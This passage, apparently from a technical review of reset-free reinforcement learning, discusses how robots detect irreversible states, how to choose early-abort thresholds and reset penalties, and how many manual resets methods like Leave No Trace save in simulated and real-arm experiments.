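Zhang and Weihs (2023) argue in *When Learning Is Out of Reach, Reset* that human labels miss many of the states that matter. If an apple is behind a bowl at the limit of the arm's reach, the state is reversible, but a robot early in training is unlikely to get the apple back. They call such states near-irreversible. Which states qualify changes as the policy improves, so no fixed list would stay correct.

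Zhang and Weihs call for a reset when the states the robot visits become less varied, as happens after an object has fallen out of reach. Their program counts non-overlapping blocks of at least $W$ steps in which a measure of variety stays below a limit $\alpha$, and calls for a reset once there are enough of them. They tried four measures, including the standard deviation and entropy of the states, and got similar results with all of them.

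The program needs no labels and no definition of a completed reset, but the choice of variables matters. An arm waving above a puck on the floor keeps changing its joint angles while the puck stays still, so a builder would want to measure the puck's position separately. Success can also look like being stuck, as in the ball-in-cup task, where a ball resting in the cup hardly moves. Zhang and Weihs largely avoid this by giving the robot a new random goal at intervals, so that it has to move again after succeeding.

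In a simulated pick-and-place task, their rule reached a high success rate with fewer training steps and far fewer resets than a fixed schedule. The schedules used the same random goals, so this comparison isolates the effect of reset timing fairly well. The rule also did at least as well as a program that requested a reset whenever the robot entered a hand-labelled irreversible state, but that program trained separate forward and backward policies, so any difference may not come from the timing.

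They also tested the method on a navigation task in which a simulated robot searches homes for a named object. After 100 million steps, the robot succeeded 55% of the time with 635 resets, while episodic training reached 50% with two million. At the halfway point, episodic training was ahead, 43% to 22%. The task has, in principle, no irreversible states, so the resets gave the robot more varied experience rather than rescuing it. The result is therefore better evidence about when a reset helps learning than about detecting accidents.

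*Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments* (Lee, 2025) also uses no task-specific knowledge. The method identifies irreversible states by encoding the behaviour that occurs in them rather than the states themselves. This could help it recognise accidents in unfamiliar places. For example, a puck on the floor to the left of the table has different coordinates from one on the right, but in both cases the arm moves and the puck doesn't. Lee reports that the method performs better than existing ones and needs fewer manual resets, in both reversible and irreversible environments.

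### Letting the agent pay for a reset

A reset can also be an ordinary action with a price. The agent then calls for help when the expected reward after a reset, minus the price, is higher than the expected reward from carrying on. If $c$ is the price and $s_0$ the starting state, the condition is

$$\gamma V(s_0)-c>\max_a Q(s,a).$$

The designer has to supply only the penalty for a human reset. This penalty could differ between accidents, which would address a limitation Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, that Leave No Trace treats a broken wine glass and a block pushed out of reach as equally bad.

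Early in training, this condition can keep an agent from asking for a reset it needs. Suppose a stuck robot gets no reward and the penalty for asking is 10. If the agent has learned to value the starting state at 50, it asks immediately. But an untrained agent may value that state at only 2, because it can't do the task yet, so it doesn't ask and stays stuck.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, gave five simulated robots an extra action that set the probability of a reset at each step. Many agents did about as well as those that the simulator reset automatically after a fall, and a few did better. But on Humanoid, the most complex robot, all four learning algorithms did considerably worse. One of them, DDPG, which Eysenbach and colleagues used in their continuous control tasks, learned a Humanoid policy that scored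 below a random policy with automatic resets.

Wan and colleagues also varied the penalty for each reset, but only with automatic resets, so an agent could reduce its penalties only by falling less often. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 usually reduced the number of resets. In one of the clearest cases, an agent trained with the SAC algorithm on Humanoid went from 215 resets per 10,000 steps to about 2, with almost no change in reward. But on a two-legged walker, the average for the same algorithm rose from 76 to 198, with wide variation between runs. Wan and colleagues conclude that the penalty needs tuning like any other setting, so a builder can't just set it to what a reset really costs.

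### Asking for advice before an accident

Under all of these rules, the agent calls a person after something has gone wrong. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) studies an agent that asks for help beforehand and never gets a reset. A mentor shows what they would do in the current state, and the agent does the same.

An example called "Heaven or Hell" shows why an agent needs a mentor. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No algorithm can tell them apart without trying one, so an agent that must avoid every irreversible mistake needs information from another source. Leave No Trace gets this information from accidents that a person then repairs.

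The agent uses a learned rule to propose an action. It then considers the earlier states where it asked the mentor because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor recommended that same action. If the distance from the current state to the most similar of these is greater than a limit $\varepsilon$, the agent asks the mentor again. Otherwise it usually acts on its own, but it occasionally asks at random times to keep improving the learned rule.

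This works only if advice carries over between similar states. Plaut and colleagues assume that an agent in state $s$ that reuses the mentor's advice from state $s'$ does at most $L\lVert s-s'\rVert$ worse than if it asked again, for some constant $L$. Near the edge of a table, $L$ would have to be large, because a push that is safe two centimetres from the edge can cause a fall at one centimetre.

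Under this and some more standard assumptions, they prove that over $T$ steps both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions of the state. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same place, so an agent that gets stuck early pays for it at every later step. Because the exponent is below 1, the average regret and the rate of questions both fall towards zero. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), had covered only the avoidance of catastrophe, without showing that the agent would also do its task well.

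The exponent is a serious obstacle for a robot. With a six-joint arm and a puck with two coordinates, $n=8$. Ignoring constants, the robot could ask about 460,000 questions in a million steps. The number of questions per step falls as $T^{-1/18}$, so halving it would take about 260,000 times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

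The proof also assumes that the agent can measure distances between states exactly, which would give it a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. A builder could use disagreement between value networks instead, but the proof would no longer apply, because the networks can share an error.

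## Choosing how cautious to be

A high abort threshold keeps the agent near its starting state, where it rarely needs help but may never reach the goal. A low threshold lets it go further, but it sometimes ends up in an irreversible state. Both problems can occur in the corridor with the pit. Suppose the goal is in cell 9, two cells before the pit, and the reset policy is fully trained. The step from cell 8 to cell 9 has a reset value of $0.9^9\approx 0.387$. At a threshold of 0.4, the program always blocks that step, so the agent never reaches the goal, even though cell 9 is not dangerous. At a threshold of 0.3, the program allows the step.

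But a threshold of 0.3 was too low for an agent that had never encountered the pit, because its critic predicted about 0.314 for the fatal step. For that agent, only a threshold between 0.314 and 0.387 allows the task and prevents the accident. At 0.35, for example, the agent can reach cell 9, and the program blocks the next step, which has a value of 0.349.

The threshold has to be below the lowest reset value along a successful attempt at the task, and a builder can measure this upper limit. If a completed reset gives a reward of 1 and returning from the goal takes 100 steps, the limit at $\gamma=0.99$ is about 0.37. With a shaped reward, once the reset policy works, the builder can guide the robot through the task by hand and record the reset values along the way. The lower limit depends on how much the critic overestimates the value of fatal actions, which the builder can usually learn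 only from accidents.

### What the threshold sweeps found

In one of their grid worlds, Eysenbach and colleagues cut manual resets by 78% when they raised the threshold from 0 to 0.4. They report in the text that the agent needed no more steps to solve the task, but in the figure's caption they say only that the number didn't increase "severely". Whether extra caution works this well depends on how the program combines the ensemble's values. The realist and pessimistic rules failed in a grid world at larger thresholds.

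On the pushing task, a threshold of 80 led to 33% fewer manual resets at nearly the same reward. On the cliff cheetah, a threshold of 10 prevented 69% of the manual resets needed in episodic training. The paper calls these "early aborts", but it must mean manual resets, because episodic training has no early aborts and the figure counts manual resets. The 69% also includes resets avoided just because the reset policy brought the cheetah back, so it doesn't measure the effect of the threshold alone. Manual resets increased in both tasks when the threshold was lower, which is clearer evidence of its effect.

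Leave No Trace tests only three thresholds per task, too few to locate the point where caution starts to do harm. Its medians also exclude runs that failed to solve the task, including any in which the agent never got away from its starting state. Every run succeeded in most of the experiments, so the exclusion probably matters little here, but anyone repeating the sweep should report failed runs separately.

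Kim and colleagues varied the threshold on the estimated probability of a successful reset and found that too much caution did harm. On the cliff cheetah, a threshold of 0.10 prevented manual resets entirely, and both higher and lower thresholds did worse. They suggest that lower thresholds let the cheetah fall, while higher ones cause so many aborts that failures add up even if the success rate stays the same. If 95% of reset attempts succeed, going from 1,000 aborts to 3,000 raises the number of manual resets from 50 to 150. Their main cheetah results used 0.05, so a better threshold might have improved them.

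Higher thresholds prevented only slightly more manual resets on peg insertion, which has no irreversible states. They lowered the forward policy's reward on both tasks. The drop was larger for the cheetah because a higher threshold directly limits how far it can run.

The most detailed recent sweep is in *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), which trained simulated robots with a recovery policy prepared in advance. The recovery policy takes over when the robot's height and tilt differ too much from standing upright, so the designer sets the boundary as a distance instead of a reset value. A tighter boundary means more caution. On Ant, a four-legged robot, *SafeExplorer* compared fixed boundaries with one that started tight and widened steadily during training.

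| Boundary on Ant | Final reward | Falls during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 25% of the widest setting | 990 | 4 |
| Fixed at 50% | 1,322 | 8,233 |
| Fixed at 75% | 724 | 17,854 |
| Fixed at 100% | 469 | 25,700 |
| Widened gradually | 2,698 | 866 |

The tightest boundary almost eliminated falls but left the robot unable to do much. The loosest gave the lowest reward and the most falls. Widening the boundary gradually gave by far the highest reward with few falls. In another comparison on Ant, widening it in four jumps led to over five times as many falls as widening it steadily.

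On Go1, another four-legged robot, a fixed boundary at 50% earned about the same reward as the gradual one (5,409 against 5,509) with fewer falls (390 against 830). A fixed setting can therefore work, but finding it takes several training runs, and a real robot would fall during each of them.

Leave No Trace widens its boundary without a schedule, because reset values rise as the reset policy improves. Lowering the threshold over time widens it further, so a builder who does this should do it slowly.

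More caution helps only if the policy that takes over is competent. Daneshmand and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-legged walker with a tight boundary. They first scored each recovery policy on 200 states in which the walker was about to fall. The policy that saved it 97% of the time reduced falls from about 38,000 with no recovery policy to 9,600. The policies that saved it 72% and 58% of the time roughly tripled falls, to about 120,000 and 116,000.

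The reset policy in Leave No Trace starts out far worse than any of these. In the corridor, an untrained reset policy that takes over in cell 2 eventually falls into the pit 18% of the time. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 would move the abort to cell 1, from which it falls in 9% of the time. Early caution can therefore help even with a poor reset policy, as long as the agent is still far from danger when that policy takes over.

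### Telling too much caution from too little

A builder needs more than the count of manual resets to judge the threshold, since an agent that never leaves its starting state has a very low count. Kim and colleagues also recorded the forward share (the fraction of all training steps that the forward policy takes) and the fraction of reset attempts that succeed. A builder needs both, because an overly cautious reset agent keeps the forward policy so close to the starting state that nearly every reset succeeds.

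| Forward share | Successful reset attempts | Manual resets | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low or falling | Nearly all | Few | Too much caution |
| High | Most | Keep rising steadily | Too little caution |
| Low | Few | Keep rising | Weak reset policy |
| Rising, then steady | Most | Level off | A suitable threshold |

In the sparse-reward rerun where the forward policy removed the peg, both figures were low, as in the third row. This pattern is easy to mistake for a threshold problem, but with a lower threshold the forward policy would have moved the peg further from the hole before the reset policy could insert it from close by.

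Whether a forward share (the fraction of steps spent in forward episodes) is low depends on how long resets take. If each forward episode lasts 100 steps and the reset takes 25, the forward share is 80%. If the reset takes 200 steps, the share is 33% even without early aborts. The fraction of forward episodes that end in an early abort, and the step at which those aborts happen, are easier to interpret.

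Forward share also measures how much the agent practices the task, which may not match how well it learns the task. On the cliff cheetah, the example-based method had about twice the forward share of Leave No Trace with shaped rewards (31% against 15%), but less than half the average return.

When manual resets don't level off, it helps to sort them by what happened just before each one. The check missed the accident if the forward policy caused it and no abort occurred, whereas in an accident after an abort, the reset policy either caused it or took over too late. Daneshmand and colleagues found a fault in their walker's boundary this way. In runs with an early version of the boundary, 61% of falls happened in episodes where the recovery policy never took over. The distance they used could not exceed about 0.55 when the walker collapsed straight down, and the boundary had widened past that.

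The same log can be used to roughly test a new threshold before anyone tries it on the robot. Suppose the forward policy's final action before 25 of the last 40 accidents scored between 0.1 and 0.2, as did 3% of harmless actions. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 would have stopped those 25 accidents. But if each harmless step independently had a 3% chance of causing a false alarm, fewer than 5% of 100-step attempts would finish without an abort. In practice, false alarms cluster in particular places, which the log shows, so fewer attempts would be lost.

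### Why excess caution can persist

An accident corrects an estimate that was too high, but if the estimate for a safe action is so low that the agent won't take it, the agent collects no direct evidence that would raise it. In the corridor, stepping right from cell 5 has a true reset value of 0.53 under the trained reset policy. If the critic's estimate is still 0.25 from earlier in training, an agent with a threshold of 0.3 stops in cell 5 in every episode, and more training on the same cells might not change that.

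In practice the estimate can still rise in other ways. A network trained on successful resets from cells 3, 4 and 5 may generalize to cell 6, or the reset policy may stray into cell 6 and come back. Neither is certain, and the estimate is least likely to rise where the unexplored region looks different from the familiar one.

A builder can collect the missing evidence by letting the robot carry out a small fraction of refused actions. Ideally, these are actions that score just below the threshold, tried while a person is in the room. If the robot gets back from nearly all of them, the estimates were too low. This test isn't worth the risk on a task where one accident would break the robot.

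Ordinary navigation training has a similar gap in its data. A simulator usually resets the robot at its first collision. Wang and colleagues point out that this removes experience of difficult obstacle layouts just when the robot collides most often. Letting the robot continue after a collision restored some of that experience, and allowing only a few collisions before a reset helped most consistently. Collisions in their experiments were harmless, so the result supports exploring past a cautious boundary only where the robot can recover.

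Frequent switching can also trap the agent. Patil and colleagues considered switching randomly between the forward and reset policies, with a probability equal to the agent's estimated competence. Even at an estimate of 0.1, a policy would run for only about ten steps on average before switching, so the agent could go back and forth in one region without exploring others. Their remedies include setting a minimum length for each policy's turn and checking for a switch in only some of the turns. Leave No Trace can't safely use either for its aborts, because a single unchecked step may put the puck over the edge.

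### Why the forward policy presses against the boundary

The cheetah gets its reward for running forward, toward the cliff. If an abort carries no penalty, nothing trains the forward policy to slow down before the edge, so it proposes a dangerous step in episode after episode. Even a very good check then fails eventually. If the check misses one fatal proposal in 1,000 and the forward policy makes one such proposal per episode, the chance of at least one accident in 2,000 episodes is about 86%.

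Training may also lead the forward policy towards the reset critic's mistakes. The forward policy changes its actions to earn more reward, and when more reward lies beyond the boundary, it gets there through actions that the critic overrates. Kim and colleagues describe the two agents' opposing aims as potentially unstable, which is consistent with the continued falls in their cliff tasks.

This pressure depends partly on how the forward critic treats the time spent on recovery. In the simulated driving tests by Honda and colleagues, a car trained as if recovery took a single step drove too aggressively and crashed in every evaluation run on all three tracks. A car trained as if each collision ended all reward crashed in 70% to 87% of runs. With their full method, the crash rate was 3% to 33%. When they discounted by the actual recovery time but didn't subtract the average reward, it was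 50% to 97%, so accounting for recovery time wasn't enough by itself.

The harshest treatment of collisions didn't produce the most careful driving. Honda and colleagues found that the true value under that treatment drops almost to zero just before a collision, and the network smoothed out the drop. Its value estimates were therefore least accurate in the moments when the car could still brake. These collisions were recoverable and the reset policy was fixed, so the percentages may not apply to a learned reset policy near a cliff.

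The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the forward reward at every abort. Research on safety filters, which replace unsafe actions with safe ones, has tested this. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that on one navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect, while at 0.1 the agent avoided interventions no matter how much this hurt its performance on the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) found a more gradual tradeoff on a simulated cheetah, where larger penalties made the final policy safer but lowered its return. With a model-based backup controller, any penalty above zero taught the agent to behave safely, but with a cruder intervention rule the penalty had to be fairly large.

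Some designers scale the penalty by how much the filter changes the action. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that in theory an optimal policy trained with filtering and penalties never outputs an action that needs correcting, but that in practice its behaviour depends on the penalty's weight and the policy is not guaranteed to be safe. An abort replaces one action with a whole reset episode, so there is no comparable change in action to measure, but the penalty could be scaled by the length of that episode instead.

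In Leave No Trace, penalising aborts has a further drawback, because the abort boundary moves outward as the reset policy improves. Early in training the program aborts close to the start, so the penalty teaches the forward policy to stay near it. Those penalised steps remain in the replay buffer after the reset policy has learned to return from much further away. A builder can start with no penalty and add one once the abort locations stop moving outward, or store the reason for each abort and recompute the penalties with the current reset critic.

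### When more caution saves time

Eysenbach and colleagues note that a higher threshold can shorten training on a real robot even if the agent needs more steps. If a run takes $n$ steps of $t_s$ seconds each and $R$ manual resets of $t_r$ seconds each, its total time is

$$T=n\,t_s+R\,t_r .$$

More caution saves time if it adds fewer than $t_r/t_s$ steps for each manual reset it prevents, where $t_r$ is the time a reset takes and $t_s$ is the time a step takes. At 25 steps a second, a robot could take 750 steps in the time of a 30-second reset, or 7,500 in the time of a five-minute one. In a simulator, where a reset takes almost no time, taking extra steps to avoid one never saves time.

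The total number of steps depends on the forward share. Suppose the task needs 150,000 forward steps, and a higher threshold lowers the forward share from 60% to 40%. The total rises from 250,000 steps to 375,000, which adds 83 minutes at 25 steps a second. To make up for that time, the higher threshold would have to prevent 167 resets if each takes 30 seconds, or 17 if each takes five minutes.

Kim and colleagues report times for their real arm that can be put into this formula. Training took 160 of the 188 minutes on the peg task and 80 of the 95 minutes on the cup task. If manual resets account for the remaining 28 minutes on the peg task, a threshold that prevented a third of them would save about nine minutes. Lengthening training by more than about 6% would outweigh that saving, so more caution had little to offer on that task with a person standing by.

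The answer changes if nobody is standing by to reset the robot. At 30 seconds per reset, 28 minutes covers 56 resets. If the robot had to wait ten minutes for each one, they would take over nine hours, and preventing a third of them would save about three hours. A threshold that more than doubled the number of training steps could then still save time. The choice of threshold may depend more on how quickly someone can reach the robot than on anything about the task.

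Being more cautious doesn't always take more steps. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) returned simulated agents to the start at random times during training. In a large grid with no dangers, agents learned fastest at an intermediate reset rate. Resets ended long detours early, and the shorter routes that remained carried information about the goal back to the start in fewer episodes. At high rates, resets interrupted too many attempts that would have reached the goal.

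In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, resets at fixed intervals gave a larger best-case gain than random ones but did worse when they were too frequent. In a task where a weak car has to build up momentum to leave a valley, very frequent resets stopped it from getting out, and in a shallower version of the valley resets didn't help at any frequency. These resets were instant, whereas a reset policy takes steps to return the agent, so an early abort would have to prevent more wasted exploration to give a net benefit.

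### When some accidents cost more than others

The formula for $T$ gives every manual reset the same weight. Leave No Trace does too, so in its example a broken wine glass counts as much as a misplaced block. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest giving each type of manual reset its own weight but did not try it.

Weighting failures by repair time can reverse which actions the program rejects. Suppose one push has a 20% chance of putting a block out of reach, which takes a person 30 seconds to fix, and another has a 5% chance of breaking a glass, which takes ten minutes to clean up and replace. If the reset policy succeeds in all other cases, the undiscounted reset values are 0.80 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, the program rejects the first push and allows the second, even though the expected repair time is 6 seconds for the first and 30 seconds for the second.

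To correct this, the program could estimate the probability $P_i(s,a)$ of each type of accident $i$ separately and allow an action only if

$$\sum_i c_i\,P_i(s,a)<B,$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of that type and $B$ is the highest expected cost that the builder accepts for one action. Separate estimates let the builder change a cost without retraining the critics. The person who does the reset has to record what went wrong, which takes one button press.

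The most serious accidents would still be the hardest to predict. A robot may lose a hundred blocks during training but break only two glasses, so its estimate of the chance of breaking a glass rests on two examples. Multiplying that uncertain estimate by a large penalty makes the robot swing between avoiding everything near a glass and ignoring the danger. For accidents that must not happen even once, using a fixed rule or replacing the glass with a plastic cup is better than relying on a learned threshold.

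The severity of accidents also affects how to read a sweep of thresholds. If a higher threshold prevents a third of all manual resets, but only the minor ones, the robot still breaks as many glasses as before. For the cup task on their real arm, Kim and colleagues plotted the irreversible states, in which the stick had fallen out, rather than all failed resets, because those failures were the most likely to need a person. A builder comparing thresholds should likewise count each type of accident separately.

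## How many manual resets the method saves

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, three of which contain irreversible states. The cheetah and the walker, both two-legged runners, each run along a platform that ends in a cliff.

| Task | Irreversible states | What the task mainly tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ball in cup | None | Whether the agent needs a reset policy at all |
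| Pusher | Puck outside the arm's workspace | Number of manual resets |
| Cliff cheetah | Beyond the cliff edge at 14 m | Number of manual resets |
| Cliff walker | Beyond the cliff edge at 6 m | Number of manual resets |
| Peg insertion | None | Whether early aborts produce a curriculum |

An accident doesn't end the episode in these tasks. A cheetah that runs off the cliff stays at the bottom until it gets a manual reset, much as a real robot would.

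Both policies learn with DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm. The default settings are 20 value networks, an abort threshold of 10, the pessimistic rule and one reset attempt. Eysenbach and colleagues allowed two reset attempts in the comparison with episodic training, to show more clearly how many resets the method could save.

### Comparison with episodic training

On the pusher task, the agent learned somewhat faster with episodic training, but Leave No Trace eventually reached the same reward with half as many manual resets. On the cliff cheetah task, Leave No Trace needed about a tenth as many manual resets as episodic training and reached a substantially higher final reward.

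Leave No Trace could save time on a real arm even though it learns the pusher task more slowly. Suppose episodic training takes 2,000 attempts of 100 steps each, at 25 steps a second, with a 30-second manual reset after each attempt. The arm would move for 2.2 hours and spend 16.7 hours waiting for resets. If Leave No Trace needed twice as many steps and half as many resets, the total would fall from about 19 hours to 13.

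When runs are the same length, part of any saving comes from failed reset attempts using up steps between manual resets. With two attempts allowed, even a useless reset policy would appear to save 50% to 75% of manual resets. The pusher result avoids this problem because it compares the manual resets needed to reach the same reward. The tenfold reduction on the cheetah is larger than this effect could produce.

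The difference between the two ways of counting might also explain an odd result in the paper. In a separate experiment on the pusher, a single reset attempt saved 64% of manual resets, although two attempts should save more than one. The 64% may come from runs of equal length, but Eysenbach and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

### Why avoiding accidents can speed up learning

Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that early aborts helped the cheetah learn because the forward policy no longer wasted exploration time at the bottom of the cliff. If the cheetah goes over the edge at step 150 of a 500-step episode, it learns nothing about running from the remaining 70% of the episode. The waste grows as the cheetah improves, because a faster runner reaches the edge sooner.

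The reset policy uses up steps too, so early aborts give the forward policy more useful practice only if they prevent enough waste. If episodic training wastes a fraction $w$ of its steps in irreversible states, and the forward share under Leave No Trace is $f$, the forward policy gets more useful steps when

$$f>1-w .$$

If the forward policy gets 40% of the steps, episodic training would have to waste more than 60% of its steps for the method to help. This may be why the method helped the cheetah but not the pusher, although the formula doesn't account for what the forward policy learns from the reset policy's data.

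Wasted steps can also do harm after the agent has left the cliff, because they displace more useful ones in the replay buffer. *The Courage to Stop* (2025) describes such data as "polluting" the buffer and proposes using statistics from the Q-values and their gradients to end unproductive episodes early.

Wu and colleagues measured how much getting stuck lowers the success rate in their simulated pick-and-place tasks. They added a script that checked for objects off the table or out of reach whenever the task changed, and reset the scene immediately if it found any. With scheduled resets 2,560 steps apart, adding the script raised SpatialVLA's success rate from 14% to 64%. The script triggers extra resets, but it also did better than periodic resets when both were limited to 1,000 resets. Unlike an early abort, it acts only after the accident, and it reads object positions directly from the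 simulator.

That result also points to a weakness in the cheetah comparison. Episodic training near a cliff would normally end the episode as soon as the cheetah fell. This would avoid most of the wasted steps without a second policy, so the difference in reward might shrink or disappear. The saving in manual resets would probably remain, because ending episodes sooner means resetting more often.

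### How strong the original evidence is

Each reported result is the median of five runs with different random seeds. The range from the lowest to the highest run contains the true median about 94% of the time ($1-2\times 0.5^5$), but it can be wide. Five runs are convincing evidence of a tenfold difference but much weaker evidence of a difference of a third, such as the one between abort thresholds on the pusher.

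The medians include only the runs that solved the task. Suppose three runs succeed with 100, 120 and 150 manual resets, and two fail after 900 and 1,000. The median is 120 for the successful runs and 150 for all five, and a builder couldn't tell from either number that two robots out of five would never have learned the task. Eysenbach and colleagues don't list the experiments in which some runs failed.

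Leave No Trace used the same DDPG settings for all the continuous tasks, with no hyperparameter search. The method is therefore less likely to have been tuned to these particular tasks, but a better-tuned episodic learner might have needed fewer attempts. Switching to two reset attempts favoured the method, though someone building a system can make the same choice.

The largest difference between these tests and a laboratory is that the program read the simulator's state directly, so it never misclassified a good reset as a failed one. If a camera-based check wrongly rejected 5% of good resets, and the program called a person after one failed check, 1,000 good resets would lead to 50 unnecessary calls, doubling the number of manual resets for a robot that otherwise needed 50.

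### An independent rerun

In 2022, Kim and colleagues reran Leave No Trace on similar tasks, with both a shaped and a sparse reset reward, and compared it with their own example-based method. They trained the ball-in-cup and peg agents on two forward tasks each, one roughly the reverse of the other. Forward episodes lasted up to 100 steps, or 500 in the cliff tasks, and every failed reset led to a manual reset. The figures are averages over five seeds.

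| Forward task | Reset policy learns from | Average return | Manual resets | Forward share | Successful reset attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catch ball | Shaped reward | 10.38 | 276 | 85.7% | 99.3% |
| | Sparse reward | 5.48 | 358 | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| | Examples | 19.51 | 331 | 79.7% | 96.8% |
| Throw ball | Shaped reward | 33.28 | 359 | 75.4% | 99.1% |
| | Sparse reward | 31.70 | 1,527 | 52.5% | 87.8% |
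| | Examples | 17.75 | 1,231 | 47.9% | 94.9% |
| Insert peg | Shaped reward | 30.50 | 251 | 71.7% | 98.5% |
| | Sparse reward | 1.60 | 7,175 | 2.6% | 74.4% |
| | Examples | 29.20 | 343 | 66.3% | 96.6% |
| Remove peg | Shaped reward | 44.57 | 1,714 | 48.9% | 93.1% |
| | Sparse reward | 0.46 | 7,407 | 0.6% | 35.3% |
| | Examples | 30.27 | 2,525 | 32.6% | 71.2% |
| Cliff cheetah | Shaped reward | 4.77 | 835 | 15.0% | 85.7% |
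| | Sparse reward | 2.96 | 765 | 15.4% | 80.3% |
| | Examples | 1.96 | 371 | 31.4% | 94.8% |
| Cliff walker | Shaped reward | 6.65 | 1,195 | 5.7% | 95.7% |
| | Sparse reward | 0.00 | 1,415 | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| | Examples | 6.29 | 1,305 | 4.2% | 68.7% |

The average return covers all of training, so a slow learner has a low average even if its final policy is good. The maximum is just under 100.

The comparison doesn't include episodic training, which would need a manual reset after every attempt. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, the last column also gives the share of attempts that needed no manual reset. With a shaped reset reward, that share was between 86% and 99%, which supports the original claim that the method saves many resets. But early aborts can make attempts very short, and a saved reset is worth little if the forward policy took only a few steps.

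This happened on the peg insertion task with the sparse reward. The forward share was 2.6%, and a reset episode could last at most 200 steps, so forward attempts averaged at most about five of the 100 steps allowed. Even after such short attempts, a quarter of the resets failed. The run used 7,175 manual resets, compared with 251 for the shaped reward. If the two runs were equally long, the sparse-reward run needed nearly 800 times as many manual resets per step of forward practice.

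The two versions used the same algorithm and the same number of networks but differed in the reset reward and its threshold, so a builder can't expect the published savings without a working reset reward. Learning from examples came close to the shaped reward on this task without a hand-written reset reward, with 343 manual resets and a forward share of 66.3%.

The number of manual resets also depends on how hard the task is to undo. With a shaped reward, removing the peg as the forward task took 1,714 manual resets, almost seven times as many as inserting it. With examples, removing it took 2,525 and inserting it took 343, which is about a sevenfold difference, although Kim and colleagues describe it as tenfold.

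Kim and colleagues meant the shaped reward to represent the best case. Training with it needed the fewest manual resets on five of the six tasks, but the most on the cliff cheetah. They suggest that a good reset reward may be hard to shape for some tasks. Partial credit for states beyond the cliff could have contributed to the cheetah result, if it raised the reset values of those states above the threshold.

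In the cliff tasks, the example-based method's count of manual resets never levelled off, so the total depends on when training stops. If the cheetah kept falling at the same rate, its 371 manual resets would become more than 700. The percentage saved in a short run is therefore weak evidence of the saving in a long one, particularly near irreversible states.

On the cliff walker, the three versions needed between 1,195 and 1,415 manual resets, a difference of less than 20%. But the forward share was 57 times as high with the shaped reward as with the sparse one.

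### Training on a real arm

Kim and colleagues also trained their example-based version from scratch on the peg and cup tasks with a physical UR3 arm. The reset policy succeeded in up to 90% of attempts.

| Task | Training time | Total time, including manual resets | Episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placing a peg | 160 minutes | 188 minutes | 1,718 |
| Carrying a cup with a stick in it | 80 minutes | 95 minutes | 644 |

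By the end, manual resets had levelled off on the peg task, as had the number of times the stick fell out on the cup task. The arm spent about 85% of the total time training, but this includes the reset policy's steps, so it doesn't show how much the arm practised the task itself.

If one reset attempt in ten failed on the peg task, and the resulting manual resets took up the remaining 28 minutes, a manual reset after every attempt would have taken roughly 4 hours 40 minutes. More attempts probably failed early in training, which would reduce the time saved.

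These manual resets must have been quick. Even if the 1,718 episodes include reset episodes, a 10% failure rate implies at least 86 manual resets, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each. The peg was fixed to the arm, so a scripted movement back to the starting pose might have been enough. Picking up a loose object from the floor would take longer, and the peg task doesn't test that. Only the cup task had a clear irreversible state.

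Kim and colleagues ran no other method on the arm, and they didn't run their own without early aborts, so the experiment doesn't measure how many manual resets the early aborts prevented. It does show that a real robot can learn with the full system in a few hours.

### Hardware tests since 2022

No later hardware test appears to have trained the forward policy, the reset policy and the abort critic together. The learned reset is more widely used. Honda and colleagues list work that applies reset-free learning to legged locomotion, cable insertion, dexterous manipulation and mobile manipulation on physical robots.

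*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test of learned aborts. On a Franka Panda arm, a learned model predicts a few steps ahead whether the task policy's proposed action will lead to a failure that needs a person to intervene. If the predicted risk is too high, a recovery policy acts instead. The predictor and the recovery policy are trained on demonstrations beforehand and then kept fixed, so the recovery policy can't improve and widen the range of actions the task policy may take.

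The task policy was fine-tuned for 50 episodes on each of three tasks: pushing a fragile object around a wall, pushing an object past a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball on uneven turf. With the check in place, the number of state-action pairs in failure fell by 73.1%. The number of times a person had to step in may not have fallen by the same amount.

Li and colleagues also report an 11.3% improvement, which is the average gain over the policy's own return before fine-tuning. By the same calculation, fine-tuning without the check gained 15.0%, but from a lower starting point. Returns varied widely between trials, so the experiment gives little evidence that the check sped up learning, though it gives good evidence that the check prevented failures.

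The preparation also took a person's time. Li and colleagues collected three sets of demonstrations per task, each taking 10 to 20 minutes. Two of the sets were only for the safety components, which therefore added 20 to 40 minutes of work. If a manual reset took 30 seconds, resetting after all 50 episodes would have taken 25 minutes, so the extra demonstrations would be worthwhile only in longer runs or where failures have serious consequences.

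In simulation, replacing the predictive model with a value network that directly estimates the risk of failure increased failures on all four tasks, by 14% to 92%, with the largest increase on the task with a rolling ball. The reset critic in Leave No Trace estimates the value of returning, not the risk of failure, but it also has to summarize everything that might happen after an action in one number.

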